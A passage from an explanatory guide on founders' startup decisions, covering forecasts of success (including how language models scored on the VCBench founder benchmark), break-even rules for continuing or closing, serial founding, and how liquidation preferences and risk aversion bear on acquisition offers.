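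Precision is the share of a model's picks who succeeded, and recall is the share of all successful founders whom the model picked. The likelihood ratios below are calculated from the precision and the 9% base rate.

| Model | Precision | Recall | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 15 |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 4.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 1.5 |

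The results imply that DeepSeek-V3 picked only about 42 of 9,000 founders, so despite its high ratio, it gave no useful information about almost all the others. GPT-4o had the best overall score, which weights precision more heavily than recall. Not being picked by GPT-4o lowers a founder's chance only from 9% to about 8%.

Precision also depends on the base rate. At the real rate of 1.9%, the odds of success are 0.019. GPT-4o's ratio of 4.2 raises the chance of success to about 7%, so more than nine in ten of its picks would fail. *VCBench* gives success rates of 5.6% for leading venture capital firms and 3.2% for the startup programme Y Combinator, which correspond to ratios of 3.1 and 1.7. It concludes that models can outperform human experts, but warns that investors can't choose freely from every startup. The test may also be easier than real investing, because its definition of failure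 seems to leave out moderately successful companies, such as one that sold for $50 million.

The models may also identify some founders and use information from their training data about what happened to them. *VCBench* removed names, employers, places and dates, then tested this by asking models to identify 300 of the successful founders. With only the founders' names removed, a model with web search identified 77% of them and one without it identified 17%. With the final profiles, the model with web search identified 15% and the one without it identified 1.3%.

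Recognising founders probably raises the scores a lot. GPT-4o's precision was 45.8% when only the names were removed from the profiles, compared with 29.1% when more detail was removed. The extra detail in the first set may have helped too, but *VCBench* attributes more of the gain to recognition. Unsuccessful founders were about a third as likely to be identifiable as successful ones, so recognising a founder is a clue that they did well. Recognition doesn't help forecast a company whose outcome hasn't happened yet.

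Older research has a similar problem. *DIALECTIC* (2026) lists studies that predicted startup outcomes from Crunchbase, Twitter and other public sources, and often reported promising accuracy. But Jang and Kaplan point out that PitchBook, a database researchers often use, shows a company's current details instead of what investors knew when they decided. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends testing models only on information from before the decision and checking whether their training data includes the outcomes.

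Later work on the same founders has raised the scores somewhat. Ihlamur's model had a precision of 32.8% and a recall of 18.0% on 4,500 founders whose outcomes the organisers had kept private, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.9. It relied heavily on whether founders had already sold or listed a company, but 84% of the successful founders hadn't. Among founders without that history, the best single predictor was experience in a related industry, and those who had it succeeded only 38% more often. University prestige didn't help, since the founders the model wrongly picked had attended slightly more prestigious universities than those it picked correctly.

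After more than 120 experiments, Ihlamur concluded that the career records limit how accurate any method can be. That limit is probably higher than Ihlamur's results suggest, because two other methods on the benchmark's leaderboard scored 34.0% and 36.6% on the overall measure, against 28.1% for Ihlamur's. Newer language models may score higher still, but however well they reason, their accuracy will be limited because a career history contains nothing about the product, the customers or the state of the market.

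One way to rule out remembered outcomes is to forecast companies that are too young to have any. *YC Bench* (2026) did this with a recent group of Y Combinator startups and found that counting early Google mentions identified, months in advance, many of those with the most traction. But it had traction data for only 11 startups, and its measure of success includes public attention, so early attention was partly predicting later attention.

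### The objection to anchoring on base rates

Some people in the startup world object that a company's fate depends on whether the co-founders fall out, how well they hire and whether they refuse to give up, and that no reference class captures these things. In their view, a founder who is strong on all three should forecast far more than 17.5%, and a forecaster who disagrees is anchoring too hard on the base rate.

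The objection is correct that these things matter and that most datasets leave them out, which is a good reason to reject a forecast based only on "most startups fail". But a trait can greatly affect success without justifying a large change in the forecast, because the base rate already includes companies that had it.

Suppose 20% of two-founder companies succeed if the founders stay together and 5% if they split up, and a quarter of teams split up. The overall success rate is then about 16%. A split cuts the chance of success by three quarters, yet a founder who knew it wouldn't happen could raise the forecast only from 16% to 20%, because most teams stay together anyway. If hiring and determination worked in the same way, and independently, a founder who knew that all three would go well could forecast a chance of about 30%, but nobody can know that in advance.

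A rarer trait could justify a bigger change. If only one founder in twenty had the necessary determination and those founders succeeded five times as often as average, a forecaster who could spot them should use much higher odds. So the argument depends on whether anyone can recognise such people beforehand, and the evidence so far is discouraging:

- In the Nigerian competition, a standard questionnaire on grit didn't predict any of the four outcomes.
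- The judges there also gave a score for overall promise that the other criteria had missed. It didn't predict success either.
- The Chicago firm's team score included the founders' skills and passion, but didn't predict large funding rounds or survival.

These results are limited because a twelve-question survey may measure determination poorly and the judges never met the founders. The companies had also passed some kind of screening, which removes many of the weakest and makes the rest harder to tell apart. This probably explains why Guzman and Stern could predict so much from registrations while McKenzie and Sansone could predict so little from detailed plans. A forecaster can fairly easily see that a biotechnology company with a patent has a better chance of a huge exit than a new café, but choosing between two biotechnology companies is much harder.

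Founders also know things that outsiders don't, such as whether a large customer is unhappy or the co-founders have stopped speaking. None of these studies tested how well founders can use that knowledge. The owners in Cooper and colleagues' survey didn't use it well, because they were very confident whether or not they were well prepared. Private knowledge should still count, but as specific facts that the founder can compare with other companies. For example, "Four of our first five employees are still here and I would hire them again" is easier to compare than "We hire well", though the founder still has to ask how many failed companies could claim the same.

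A founder's determination is particularly weak evidence when the company has already lasted eighteen months. Every company in a well-chosen reference class also lasted that long, so most of their founders must have been determined too. Refusing to give up can also keep a company open for years without bringing it closer to $1 million.

### How far to move from the base rate

Most of the likelihood ratios in the table are approximate conversions from published rates, and each applies only to the outcome in its row.

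| Evidence | Outcome | Likelihood ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration details in the top 5% of all new companies | Listing or high-value sale | 14 | Guzman and Stern |
| Investment from the Chicago firm | Raising $10 million or more | 5.5 | Jang and Kaplan |
| Pick by the career-records model | Exit or funding above $500 million | 4.9 | Ihlamur |
| Pick by GPT-4o | Exit or funding above $500 million | 4.2 | *VCBench* |
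| Pick by one of the better models in Nigeria | Top tenth by staff or profits | 2.3 | McKenzie and Sansone |
| Growth of 20% a month at $1 million of ARR | $20 million of ARR | Under 2 | Poyar |
| Investor with five past successes | Successful investment | 1.6 | Jackson and Strebulaev |
| Unusually high interest from mentors | Regular sales | 1.2 | Scott and colleagues |

A ratio of 1.2 is too small to argue about. A ratio of 2 raises a probability of 17.5% to 30%, which could change a decision, and a ratio of 5 raises it to just over 50%. The largest ratio in the table mostly reflects differences between kinds of company, so a founder who has chosen a close reference class has already accounted for it.

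A founder could give each piece of evidence a ratio, leaving out anything that helped to choose the reference class. Age, determination, a prestigious degree, a polished plan and praise from an expert would each get a ratio of 1. Relevant industry experience or a proven investor can justify up to about 1.5. Fast growth, or existing customers who keep paying more, can justify up to about 2, and the opposite signs should lower the odds by as much. Where two pieces of evidence overlap, only the stronger one should count. The founder would then multiply the remaining ratios together and keep the product between one third and 3.

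For the founder with a 17.5% forecast, those limits allow anything from about 7% to 39%. The limits are a judgement, not a result from any study. They are tighter than the Chicago firm's 5.5 because that firm could compare thousands of companies, while a founder is judging one and badly wants it to succeed. Anyone who goes beyond 3 should be able to name a group of past companies with the same evidence and show how they turned out.

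The limits don't apply to events that change the company's position. If a customer signs a contract worth $400,000 a year, ARR immediately rises from $150,000 to $550,000. The founder should then replace the old forecast with one based on companies that had about $550,000 in ARR at the same age.

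## Deciding whether to continue, close or start another company

The founder with $150,000 in revenue has a 17.5% chance of reaching $1 million of ARR by the company's third anniversary. Whether that justifies staying depends on what the next eighteen months would cost and what reaching $1 million would be worth.

The founder can decide whether to continue one stage at a time, which is easier than deciding the company's whole future at once. A stage is a period of work that ends with a result, after which the founder is free to stop.

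### The break-even chance

Suppose a stage costs the founder C. If the company reaches the milestone, the founder gains G, and otherwise the founder stops and gains nothing. With a chance p of reaching the milestone, continuing is worth p × G − C on average, and stopping now is worth zero. The two are equal when:

p* = C / G

Suppose a job would pay this founder $100,000 a year more than the company does. Staying another 18 months would then cost $150,000 in forgone pay. If reaching the milestone would be worth $1 million to the founder, the break-even chance of reaching it is 150,000 / 1,000,000, or 15%. At a 17.5% chance, continuing is worth an average of $25,000 more than leaving.

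Small corrections can remove that thin margin. For example, if the founder owns the whole company and would spend $40,000 of its cash during the stage, the cost is $190,000 and the break-even chance is 19%.

The gain is harder to estimate than the cost. It has nothing to do with the $1 million of revenue, which belongs to the company. It is the amount the founder can expect to receive personally from that point on, after tax and after subtracting the cost of any further years of work. It has to be an average that includes the companies that reach $1 million and then stall. A gain of $500,000 would put the break-even chance at 30%, and a gain of $2 million would put it at 7.5%, so a founder who wants to stay can always find a figure that allows it. (The next section covers sale proceeds, and why a founder who dislikes risk should ask for better odds than p*.)

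Co-founders can agree on the forecast and still be right to choose differently. Suppose one could earn $300,000 a year more elsewhere and the other $50,000, and each would gain $1 million if the company succeeds. Staying for eighteen months would mean forgoing $450,000 and $75,000 respectively, so the first breaks even at a 45% chance of success and the second at 7.5%. If both put the chance at 17.5%, the first should leave and the second should stay.

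### A milestone that can change the decision

Being able to stop early can make a bad plan reasonable. Suppose a founder is considering two more years at $150,000 a year, and success at the end would be worth $1.2 million. The first year has a 30% chance of going well. The chance of success is 60% after a good first year and 2% after a bad one.

- A founder who works both years regardless has a 19.4% chance of success, worth about $233,000, and pays $300,000. The average loss is $67,000.
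- A founder who stops after a bad first year always pays $150,000. In the 30% of cases where the year goes well, the second year is worth $720,000 − $150,000, or $570,000. The average gain is $21,000.

The second founder does better only if they actually stop after a bad year. A founder who would find a reason to continue has in effect committed to both years, so the first calculation is the right one for judging their plan.

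A milestone is therefore useful only if one of its possible results would change what the founder does. In the earlier renewals example, the founder's forecast rose from 17.5% to about 30% if existing customers were paying more than a year ago, and fell to about 11% if they weren't. With a break-even chance of 15%, the founder would continue after the first result and close after the second. If the break-even chance were 5%, the founder would continue either way and have no reason to wait for the result.

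Using the same numbers, knowing the result in advance is worth about $27,000, or roughly three months of this founder's forgone pay, because there is a 65% chance of the bad result and continuing after it would lose an average of $42,000. If the founder could find out in a month by asking customers to sign annual contracts, that is worth doing before committing to another eighteen months.

Many startup milestones fail this test. A common one is launching a new version of the product, which companies that are about to fail also do.

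### Money already spent

Suppose the founder has already put $200,000 into the company. They have spent that money whether they close today or continue, so it can't affect which is better. The two options differ only by what the founder would gain or lose in the next stage.

A company with a working product and paying customers has better odds than one without, so the forecast already includes what past spending achieved. Those results can also count against continuing. If $200,000 brought in only two customers, the next $200,000 may not do much better.

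IESE Business School reports Johannes Müller-Trede's argument that honouring past, or "sunk", costs isn't always irrational, and that a lot depends on whether people call it honouring sunk costs or perseverance. One possible reason is that stopping can do harm. A founder who has promised customers three years of support may damage their reputation by closing after two. The break-even rule can include that damage, because it lies in the future, and still leave out the money already spent.

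### Going back to paid work

The calculation so far assumes that a founder who stops can take a job at the usual salary. Continuing would be riskier if a failed company lowered the founder's pay for years afterwards. Suppose failing at the end of the next stage would cost the founder a further $75,000 in salary over the following decade. The break-even chance would then rise from 15% to about 21%, and the founder would do better to leave now.

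The evidence suggests that most founders don't face a large penalty. *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship* (Manso, 2016) argues that earlier research made self-employment look worse than it is by ignoring that people can try an idea and then give it up. Suppose someone earns $60,000 a year in a job. If they work for themselves, they have a 30% chance of earning $100,000 a year and a 70% chance of earning $30,000, and they learn which after a year. A survey of people in their first year would find average earnings of $51,000, which would make self-employment look like a mistake. But those who earn $30,000 can return to a $60,000 job after that year, so the people who try self-employment average about $71,000 a year over twenty years.

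Manso tested this on 5,415 Americans followed from 1980 to 2012, according to Nordic Business Forum's *How Safe Is Entrepreneur’s Livelihood If Failing in Business?*. Almost 52% of self-employment spells lasted less than two years. People who had ever been self-employed earned slightly more over their lifetimes than those who hadn't, and those who failed and went back to a job earned almost as much as similar people who had never left. *Self-Employment Dynamics and the Returns to Entrepreneurship* (Dillon and Stanton, 2017) also finds that the option to return to a job raises the expected lifetime value of self-employment. Most self-employed people don't run startups, though, and those who choose self-employment may be more able than people who look similar in the data but don't choose it.

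Catherine (2022), in *Keeping options open*, used French administrative records of founders who created jobs to fit a model of people moving between their own businesses and paid work. Catherine estimated that being able to return to employment was worth 6.4 times the average net wage to a new founder, or €136,000 in 2018. Founders also behaved as if they valued the non-financial benefits of running a business at about €8,250 a year. Together, the option to return and these benefits explained 42% of new firms in the model.

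A founder shouldn't add the €136,000 to the gain from continuing, because the break-even rule already assumes that the founder can stop and take a job, and adding it would count that option twice. The founder can, however, subtract the non-financial benefits from the cost of continuing. If this founder would pay $10,000 a year to keep their independence, eighteen months cost $135,000 instead of $150,000, and the break-even chance falls to 13.5%. If a founder has come to dread the work, the cost and the break-even chance rise instead.

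Venture-backed founders seem to do particularly well when they return to employment. *Failing Just Fine*, by Amornsiripanitch, Gompers and colleagues, used more than 5 million résumés to measure the seniority of job titles by how long people usually take to reach them. Founders who left their startups got jobs about three years more senior than those of people who had been their peers just before they founded their companies. Even founders whose companies failed were ahead of their peers. Founders' careers had already been advancing unusually fast before they started a company, which may explain some of the gap, and a more senior title doesn't always come with higher pay.

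All of this research compares founders with people who never started a company. The founder of an eighteen-month-old company already has whatever benefit comes from having been a founder, and nobody has measured how much another eighteen months would add.

### Founder pay

How much a stage costs a founder also depends on the salary the company pays. *Founder-CEO Compensation and Selection into Venture Capital-Backed Entrepreneurship* (Ewens, Nanda and Stanton, 2020) uses pay surveys of venture-backed American technology companies from 2015 and 2017. Founder-CEOs earned an average of $85,000 a year in cash while their company was still defining its first product. Once the product was at least in development, they averaged $165,000, even if the company had no revenue. In mature companies with revenue above $10 million, they averaged over $240,000.

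Some of that increase comes from companies being older and better funded. After adjusting for age, funding, revenue, industry and region, Ewens and colleagues estimate that having a product raises cash pay by about 44%. The surveys don't track individual companies, so the increase could partly reflect weaker companies closing before they had a product. A separate calculation designed to account for those closures gave 42%.

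Someone who could earn $225,000 in a job therefore gives up about $140,000 a year before the company has a product and $60,000 a year afterwards. To break even on one year's lost pay, the founder needs a 14% chance of gaining $1 million before the product exists, but only a 6% chance afterwards. A founder whose company has a product can reasonably continue at odds that would have been unacceptable a year earlier, although the higher pay doesn't make the company more likely to succeed.

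Waiting for the pay raise that comes with a product is a poor plan if no product is coming. Among companies without a product, founders earned no more in year four than in year one, and these companies rarely reached a fifth year. The raise also comes with less job security. Ewens and colleagues found that investor-backed companies replaced about 1.2% of founding chief executives per year before they had a product and about 5.8% per year afterwards.

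None of this helps a founder without investors, whose pay depends on what customers bring in.

### Starting another company

Some founders would rather start another company than take a job. The best-known evidence doesn't show that founders whose first company failed do better the second time, though many assume that what they have learned will help them.

*Performance persistence in entrepreneurship* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2010) covers 8,753 founders of venture-backed companies that started by 2000. The researchers counted a company as a success if it had gone public or filed to do so by the end of 2007, and estimated each founder's chance of success, holding other characteristics equal.

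| Founder's record | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Succeeded with an earlier company | 30.3% |
| Failed with an earlier company | 21.8% |
| First company | 20.9% |

Articles often quote 20% for founders who had failed and 18% for first-time founders. *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital* (Lerner, 2010), a summary by one of the researchers, gives those figures, which differ from the published ones. The gap between the two groups is small in either version.

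The percentages are far too high for a forecast today, since only about 3% of the exits that Azevedo and colleagues recorded were stock market listings. The ratios are more useful. Founders who had succeeded before had about 1.6 times the odds of first-time founders, and those who had failed before had about 1.05 times the odds, a difference too small to matter.

Even 1.05 may be too high. The data include failed founders only if investors backed them again, and investors presumably chose the more promising ones. On the other hand, "failure" here includes founders who sold their company at a good price without listing it. Research on repeat founders outside venture capital is more mixed, and includes people who did well after a failure and others who failed after a success.

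Skill is a more plausible explanation than experience for why successful founders do better the second time. If founders improved by running a company, those who failed should have improved too, but they barely did. The study found signs of one skill, choosing the right industry at the right time. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. Founders who had started in a good industry and year were more likely to do so again, and their next companies did better than those of founders who had succeeded in a bad industry and year.

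The third explanation is better access to engineers, customers and investors, who are more willing to commit to someone who has already succeeded. This would help even a founder who had only been lucky. One result fits both this explanation and the skill explanation. First-time founders succeeded more often when backed by an experienced venture capital firm than by a less experienced one (20.9% against 14.3%), as did founders who had previously failed (25.9% against 17.7%). For founders who had previously succeeded, the rates were almost the same (32.2% against 31.6%). These founders may not need the firm's contacts, or less experienced investors may also be able to recognise them.

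The founder with $150,000 in revenue would face worse odds with a new company than with the present one. If a third of software startups never find a paying customer, about 9% of all new ones reach $1 million in revenue within three years of starting to charge. The new company would also need at least three years to get there instead of eighteen months, at a cost of $300,000. At 9% odds, reaching $1 million would have to be worth more than $3.3 million to break even, without counting the option to stop early. Boredom with the current product isn't enough reason to switch. The new idea needs a much larger market, or evidence of demand that the current company lacks.

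If the founder has such an idea, continuing requires a higher chance of success, and how much higher depends on whether the idea can wait. Suppose the new company would be worth an average of $50,000 more than taking a job. If staying means losing the chance to start it for good, that $50,000 is part of the cost of staying, and the break-even chance rises from 15% to 20%. If the founder could still start it after the current company fails, the break-even chance rises only to 15.8%. The computer companies of 1983 and 1985 suggest that some ideas can't wait two years.

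### How people stop

People often continue after they have good reason to stop. *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza) surveyed independent inventors whom experts had advised to give up their projects. Of these, 29% kept spending money and 51% kept spending time. Optimists spent 166% more than pessimists, and inventors who had spent more before the advice also spent more after it. *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?* (Adomdza) found that the longer inventors had worked on a project, the more they discounted the advice.

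Training can change this. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) reports four randomised trials with 759 firms in Milan, Turin and London between 2016 and 2019. Every firm took a course on business models, customer interviews, surveys and experiments. Half also learned to write down a theory of why their business should work and test predictions derived from it. One London retailer believed customers wanted solutions to problems rather than technical products. He advertised some memory cards as the solution for particular devices and others in the usual way, and the cards advertised as solutions sold much better.

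The extra training raised the share of founders who closed their project by 9.8 percentage points, and trained founders closed about 2.7 weeks earlier on average. They were also more likely to change direction once, and less likely to do so more than twice. Their revenue was about €7,000 higher on average, but most firms had little or no revenue and a few had a lot, so that average depends heavily on a few firms.

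Closing more projects helps only if founders close the right ones, and training might just have made them more critical of everything. Coali, Gambardella and Novelli (2024) tested this in *Scientific decision-making, project selection and longer-term outcomes* by following the 382 founders in two of the trials for about five years.

| | Trained to test hypotheses | Standard course |
|---|---|---|
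| Closed within 66 weeks | 45.3% | 31.8% |
| Closed after about five years | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| Launched a company from the project | 18.9% | 12.5% |
| New project ideas per founder since | 0.81 | 0.48 |

Most founders in both groups eventually closed their projects, and the trained founders differed mainly in closing sooner. Trained founders who later closed had lowered their estimate of the project's value by the eighth week, while founders on the standard course stayed about as hopeful until much later. Two consultants scored the original pitches without knowing who had closed, and they rated the projects that trained founders dropped no higher than those the other founders dropped.

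The five-year results are less certain than the early ones because the six-point difference in closures could be due to chance, and the researchers relied on web searches for the 100 founders they couldn't reach. The founders were at a very early stage and worked on their projects for an average of 11 hours a week. Someone with customers, staff and eighteen months of full-time work behind them may find it harder to stop. Still, there is no sign in the trials that strict testing makes founders abandon good ideas.

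Some evidence supports choosing change when a decision is close. For *Heads or Tails* (2020), Levitt set up a website where people who couldn't make up their minds let a virtual coin decide. They tossed it 22,511 times, including 2,186 times on whether to quit a job and 893 times on whether to start a business. People whose toss came up for a change were about 25% more likely to make it. For important decisions, they were also happier six months later than those whose toss came up against a change. If people had been weighing such choices correctly, the two groups should have been equally happy. Levitt says in *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020) that anyone who can't decide should "choose the action that represents a change".

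A founder should give this result only a little weight. The participants were mostly fans of Levitt's books and podcast or readers of similar sites, they rated their own happiness, and only 8,159 surveys came back after six months. None of the listed questions was about closing a company. The result also applies only to people who are truly undecided. The founder with a 17.5% forecast and a 15% break-even chance is close to undecided and could reasonably treat the result as a reason to leave, but a founder with a 40% forecast could not.

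### Late successes

People often object that rules like these would have stopped some excellent companies, and cite Clay, a sales-software company that spent years searching for a market before it grew quickly.

The break-even rule can justify continuing despite poor odds, because the acceptable odds fall as the gain rises. If two more years cost $200,000 and success would bring the founder $30 million, the break-even chance is about 0.7%. The decision then depends on how many similar companies would have to continue for each late success.

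Suppose 100 companies have stalled. If they all continued for two more years, at a cost of $200,000 per founder, two would succeed and 98 would fail. Suppose also that a quick test of demand would stop 80% of the 98 that would fail, but also one of the two that would succeed.

| What the founders do | Companies that continue | Total forgone pay | Net result if success pays $5 million | Net result if it pays $30 million |
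|---|---|---|---|---|
| All continue | 100 | $20 million | −$10 million | +$40 million |
| Those that pass the test continue | About 21 | $4.1 million | +$0.9 million | +$25.9 million |
| All stop | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With a payoff of $5 million, the test is the best policy even though it loses half of the successes. With $30 million, it is better for everyone to continue. The two policies do equally well at about $16 million.

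So the objection is right if late successes are large and common enough. But the published founder payoffs imply that only about 2% of all venture-backed founders receive more than $30 million, and the chance must be lower for companies that have stalled for years, and lower still if they are self-funded. The totals also don't show how the losses are distributed. If all 100 continue, 98 founders give up $200,000 each and get nothing. Investors who hold shares in many of the companies don't share that loss, so their encouragement to keep going is weak evidence of what is good for a particular founder.

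The trials are too small to show whether training makes founders close projects that would have become huge successes. If one project in a thousand becomes a huge success, a group of 190 trained founders has only a 17% chance of including at least one.

Stories of late success also leave out the companies that waited just as long and then closed, and they tend not to distinguish between two kinds of persistence. Some companies grow slowly but steadily. About half of the ChartMogul companies that reached $1 million within ten years took more than five, so a founder whose revenue is still rising in year four has more reason to continue than one whose revenue is flat. Other companies succeed late because they change their product or the customers they sell to. A founder planning such a change should forecast the result as a new business, counting the staff, cash and contacts it would inherit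 but not the years already spent.

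## Deciding whether to accept an offer to buy the company

A buyer offers one price for the whole company, and the founders may receive most of it or none. In a company with outside investors, how much the founders receive depends mainly on the liquidation preference, which is the investors' right to take a set sum first.

### What the founders would receive

Most investors now hold a 1× non-participating preference. They can take either the amount they invested (1×) or their percentage of the price, but not both (non-participating). If investors put in $5 million for 25% of the shares, they will take the larger of $5 million and a quarter of the price. If the price is below $5 million, they will take all of it.

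| Sale price | A quarter of the price | Investors take | Left for founders and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $1 million | $4 million | $0 |
| $10 million | $2.5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| $20 million | $5 million | $5 million | $15 million |
| $40 million | $10 million | $10 million | $30 million |

At prices above $20 million (5 / 0.25), the investors receive more by converting, which means giving up the preference and taking their percentage of the price. Between $5 million and $20 million, they receive $5 million whatever the price. If a founder persuades the buyer to pay $12 million instead of $10 million, the founders and staff receive all of the extra $2 million, so they can't expect the investors to bargain hard for it.

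Cooley's *Q3 2026 Venture Financing Report* (2026) covers 162 financings that the law firm handled. Of these, 97.5% had a 1× preference and 98.1% were non-participating. HSBC Innovation Banking (2026) found lower percentages, 93% and 86%, in more than 500 American deals. Both sources cover new investments, but a company now for sale may have issued its shares years ago on other terms. With a participating preference, the investors in the example would take their $5 million and then a quarter of the rest, so a $10 million sale would leave founders and staff $3.75 million instead of $5 million.

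Each funding round normally has its own preference, and its investors decide separately whether to convert. Suppose seed investors paid $2 million for shares that now make up 15% of a company, Series A investors paid $10 million for 20%, and the founders and staff own the other 65%. In a $30 million sale, the Series A investors take their $10 million preference, because 20% of the price is only $6 million. The seed investors convert and split the remaining $20 million with the founders and staff in the ratio 15 to 65. The founders and staff get $16.25 million, which is less than the $19.5 million they would get from 65% of the full price.

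The founders then share what is left with staff and any other ordinary shareholders. Carta's *Founder Ownership Report 2026* (2026) reports that the median founding team owns about 56% of the company after a seed round. If the founders in the first example held 56% and the staff 19%, the founders would get about $3.7 million of the $5 million left from a $10 million sale.

The company's debts and the advisers' fees come out before shareholders receive anything. In that $10 million sale, $1.5 million of debts and fees would cut the amount for founders and staff by 30%, to $3.5 million, because the investors would still take their $5 million.

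The buyer may also pay part of the price later, or only if the company meets sales targets or the founders stay. A payment that depends on staying is partly salary. If a founder must stay two more years to receive $1 million, and would earn $100,000 a year less than they could elsewhere, the payment is worth at most $800,000.

In the United States, tax on the sale can depend heavily on how long the founder has held the shares. The VC Corner's *A Founder’s Guide to the Secondary Market in 2026* (2026) explains that, for qualifying small-company shares issued up to 4 July 2025, up to $10 million of gain is free of federal tax after five years, with no exemption before then. Selling a month too early could add about $714,000 in tax on a $3 million gain, at the top federal rate of 23.8%. Qualifying shares issued later get a partial exemption after three years, so nobody can use the partial exemption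 until July 2028. Some states, including California, tax the gain anyway.

### Why a smaller sure sum can be the better choice

Suppose a founder has $300,000, and a buyer offers the founder $500,000 after tax. Continuing would bring a 10% chance of $15 million after tax and a 90% chance of nothing, which averages $1.5 million. Accepting the offer could still be right, because the first $500,000 would probably change the founder's life far more than the last $500,000 of a $15 million payoff.

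The certainty equivalent is the guaranteed amount that a person would accept in place of a risky payoff. Calculating it means assuming how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to them as they get richer. A common assumption, called log utility, is that every doubling of wealth is worth the same, whether from $300,000 to $600,000 or from $3 million to $6 million.

Winning $15 million would multiply this founder's wealth by 51, which is about 5.67 doublings. A 10% chance of that is worth 0.567 of a doubling, which would take $300,000 to about $445,000. The certainty equivalent is therefore about $145,000, less than a tenth of the average. The general formula, for wealth W and a chance p of receiving X, is:

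certainty equivalent = W × ((W + X) / W)ᵖ − W

Economists measure this kind of caution as relative risk aversion. Someone at 0 cares only about the average outcome, log utility corresponds to 1, and higher numbers mean more caution. Founders can roughly estimate their own by imagining a coin toss that would either double everything they have or take part of it away. A person at 1 would risk losing up to half, and a person at 2 up to a third. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collected 1,021 estimates from 92 studies and, after correcting for publication bias, found an average of 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance.

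The same 10% chance of $15 million is worth much more to a richer founder:

| Founder's wealth | Certainty equivalent at risk aversion 1 | At risk aversion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $145,000 | $33,000 |
| $1 million | $320,000 | $103,000 |
| $3 million | $589,000 | $273,000 |
| $10 million | $960,000 | $638,000 |
| $30 million | $1.24 million | $1.03 million |

At a risk aversion of 1, a founder with $1 million should accept the $500,000 and a founder with $3 million should refuse it.

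Most founders can go back to work, so their savings are only part of what they have to live on. If a founder has $300,000 in savings and future pay worth $1.7 million today, the total is $2 million, and the certainty equivalent at a risk aversion of 1 rises from $145,000 to about $477,000. That is probably too high, because nobody can spend most of their future pay in advance, but $145,000 is too low for someone who can easily find a good job.

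### Estimates for venture-backed founders

Azevedo and colleagues used their payoff data to estimate how much pay a person should be willing to give up to found a venture-backed company. Someone who doesn't mind risk would give up the full expected payoff, about $350,000 a year. Someone with a risk aversion of 0.9, $246,000 in savings and a job paying $115,000 after tax would give up only about $28,000. At a risk aversion of 2, the figure is about $10,000.

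Actual pay cuts can be much larger. Elsewhere in the study, Azevedo and colleagues assume that founders earn 40% of what a job would pay them, a cut of about $67,000 a year at the study's median wage of $112,000.

Hall and Woodward found that a founder with a risk aversion of 2 would value the whole venture at slightly more than zero. In the 2008 version, they estimated that value at about $250,000 for someone with $1 million in assets and a job paying $300,000, and $1.3 million for someone with $20 million in assets. When Azevedo and colleagues repeated the calculation for the person with $1 million using their newer data, the value fell to about −$1.2 million in 2025 dollars, so by that estimate this person should have kept the job.

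These estimates apply to the start of a venture, when nobody knows how it will do. A founder with an offer knows much more, so the estimates don't determine what a particular company is worth. But they do show that a reasonable discount for risk can be very large.

Founders may also value independence, which neither set of estimates counts. According to Hurst and Pugsley, about half of American small-business owners say non-financial benefits were among their reasons for going into business. But Bhandari, Kass and colleagues (2026), in *On the Nature of Entrepreneurship*, used American tax records and found only a limited role for such motives. Owners' survey answers may not reflect what drives their choices, and both studies cover business owners in general rather than startup founders in particular.

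If a founder values independence at $10,000 a year, ten more years of it are worth at most $100,000. That could change a close decision, but not a choice between $145,000 and $500,000. Selling can also give a founder more independence later. Hall and Woodward note that wealth from one success makes a second startup much more attractive compared with a job, because the founder can bear more risk.

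The estimates omit some financial benefits too. Hall and Woodward's model assumes founders stay until the company exits, so it leaves out the value of being able to quit. Neither study includes money from shares that founders sell privately before an exit. Including these benefits would raise the estimated value of starting a company, though probably not enough to bring its value to a cautious person close to the average payoff.

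### When investors and founders disagree

Investors sometimes want to sell when the founders don't. Suppose a buyer offers $6 million for the company whose investors paid $5 million for 25%. If the company continues instead, it is equally likely to sell later for $2 million or $20 million.

| | Investors | Founders and staff |
|---|---|---|
| Sell now for $6 million | $5 million | $1 million |
| Continue and sell for $2 million | $2 million | $0 |
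| Continue and sell for $20 million | $5 million | $15 million |
| Average from continuing | $3.5 million | $7.5 million |

The investors prefer the $6 million sale, although the company is worth $11 million on average if it continues. They would bear most of the loss if it did badly and gain nothing if it did well.

Investors may also want to continue when a founder would rather sell. Suppose the offer is $20 million, and continuing would give a 10% chance of a $400 million sale and a 90% chance of nothing. The investors would receive $5 million now or an average of $10 million later, so they want to continue. A founder who gets half of what is left for founders and staff would receive $7.5 million now or a 10% chance of $150 million, ignoring tax. If the founder has $300,000 of other wealth and a risk aversion of 1, that chance is worth about as much as a certain $260,000. This founder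 would need a 52% chance of the $400 million sale to turn down the offer, while investors with many other companies would need only 5%.

Investors may want to sell for reasons unrelated to the company. Broughman and Fried (2013), in *Carrots & Sticks*, note that a fund may be nearing the end of its life, or its managers may want a completed sale to show potential investors in their next fund. Bian, Li and Nigro, in *Conflicting Fiduciary Duties and Fire Sales of VC-backed Start-ups*, found that funds under pressure to raise cash sold companies for substantially less.

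Investors who want a sale often need the founders' cooperation, and some pay for it. Broughman and Fried studied 50 Silicon Valley companies sold in 2003 and 2004. In 45% of the sales, investors agreed to bonuses for managers or an extra payment to ordinary shareholders, which together averaged 9% of the price. Managers' bonuses averaged $1.63 million in the 16 companies that paid them. Investors rarely used threats. The sample is small and old, but founders whose shares would bring them little can reasonably ask for such a payment, especially if the buyer wants them to stay.

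A bonus for managers can leave other shareholders with less. *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation* (Laster, 2013) is a Delaware court ruling on the 2005 sale of Trados, a translation-software company, for $60 million. Trados had increased its revenue every year. At the end of 2003, one investor on its board expected the company to grow by 50% the next year, but thought his firm owned too little of it to recover more than part of its investment.

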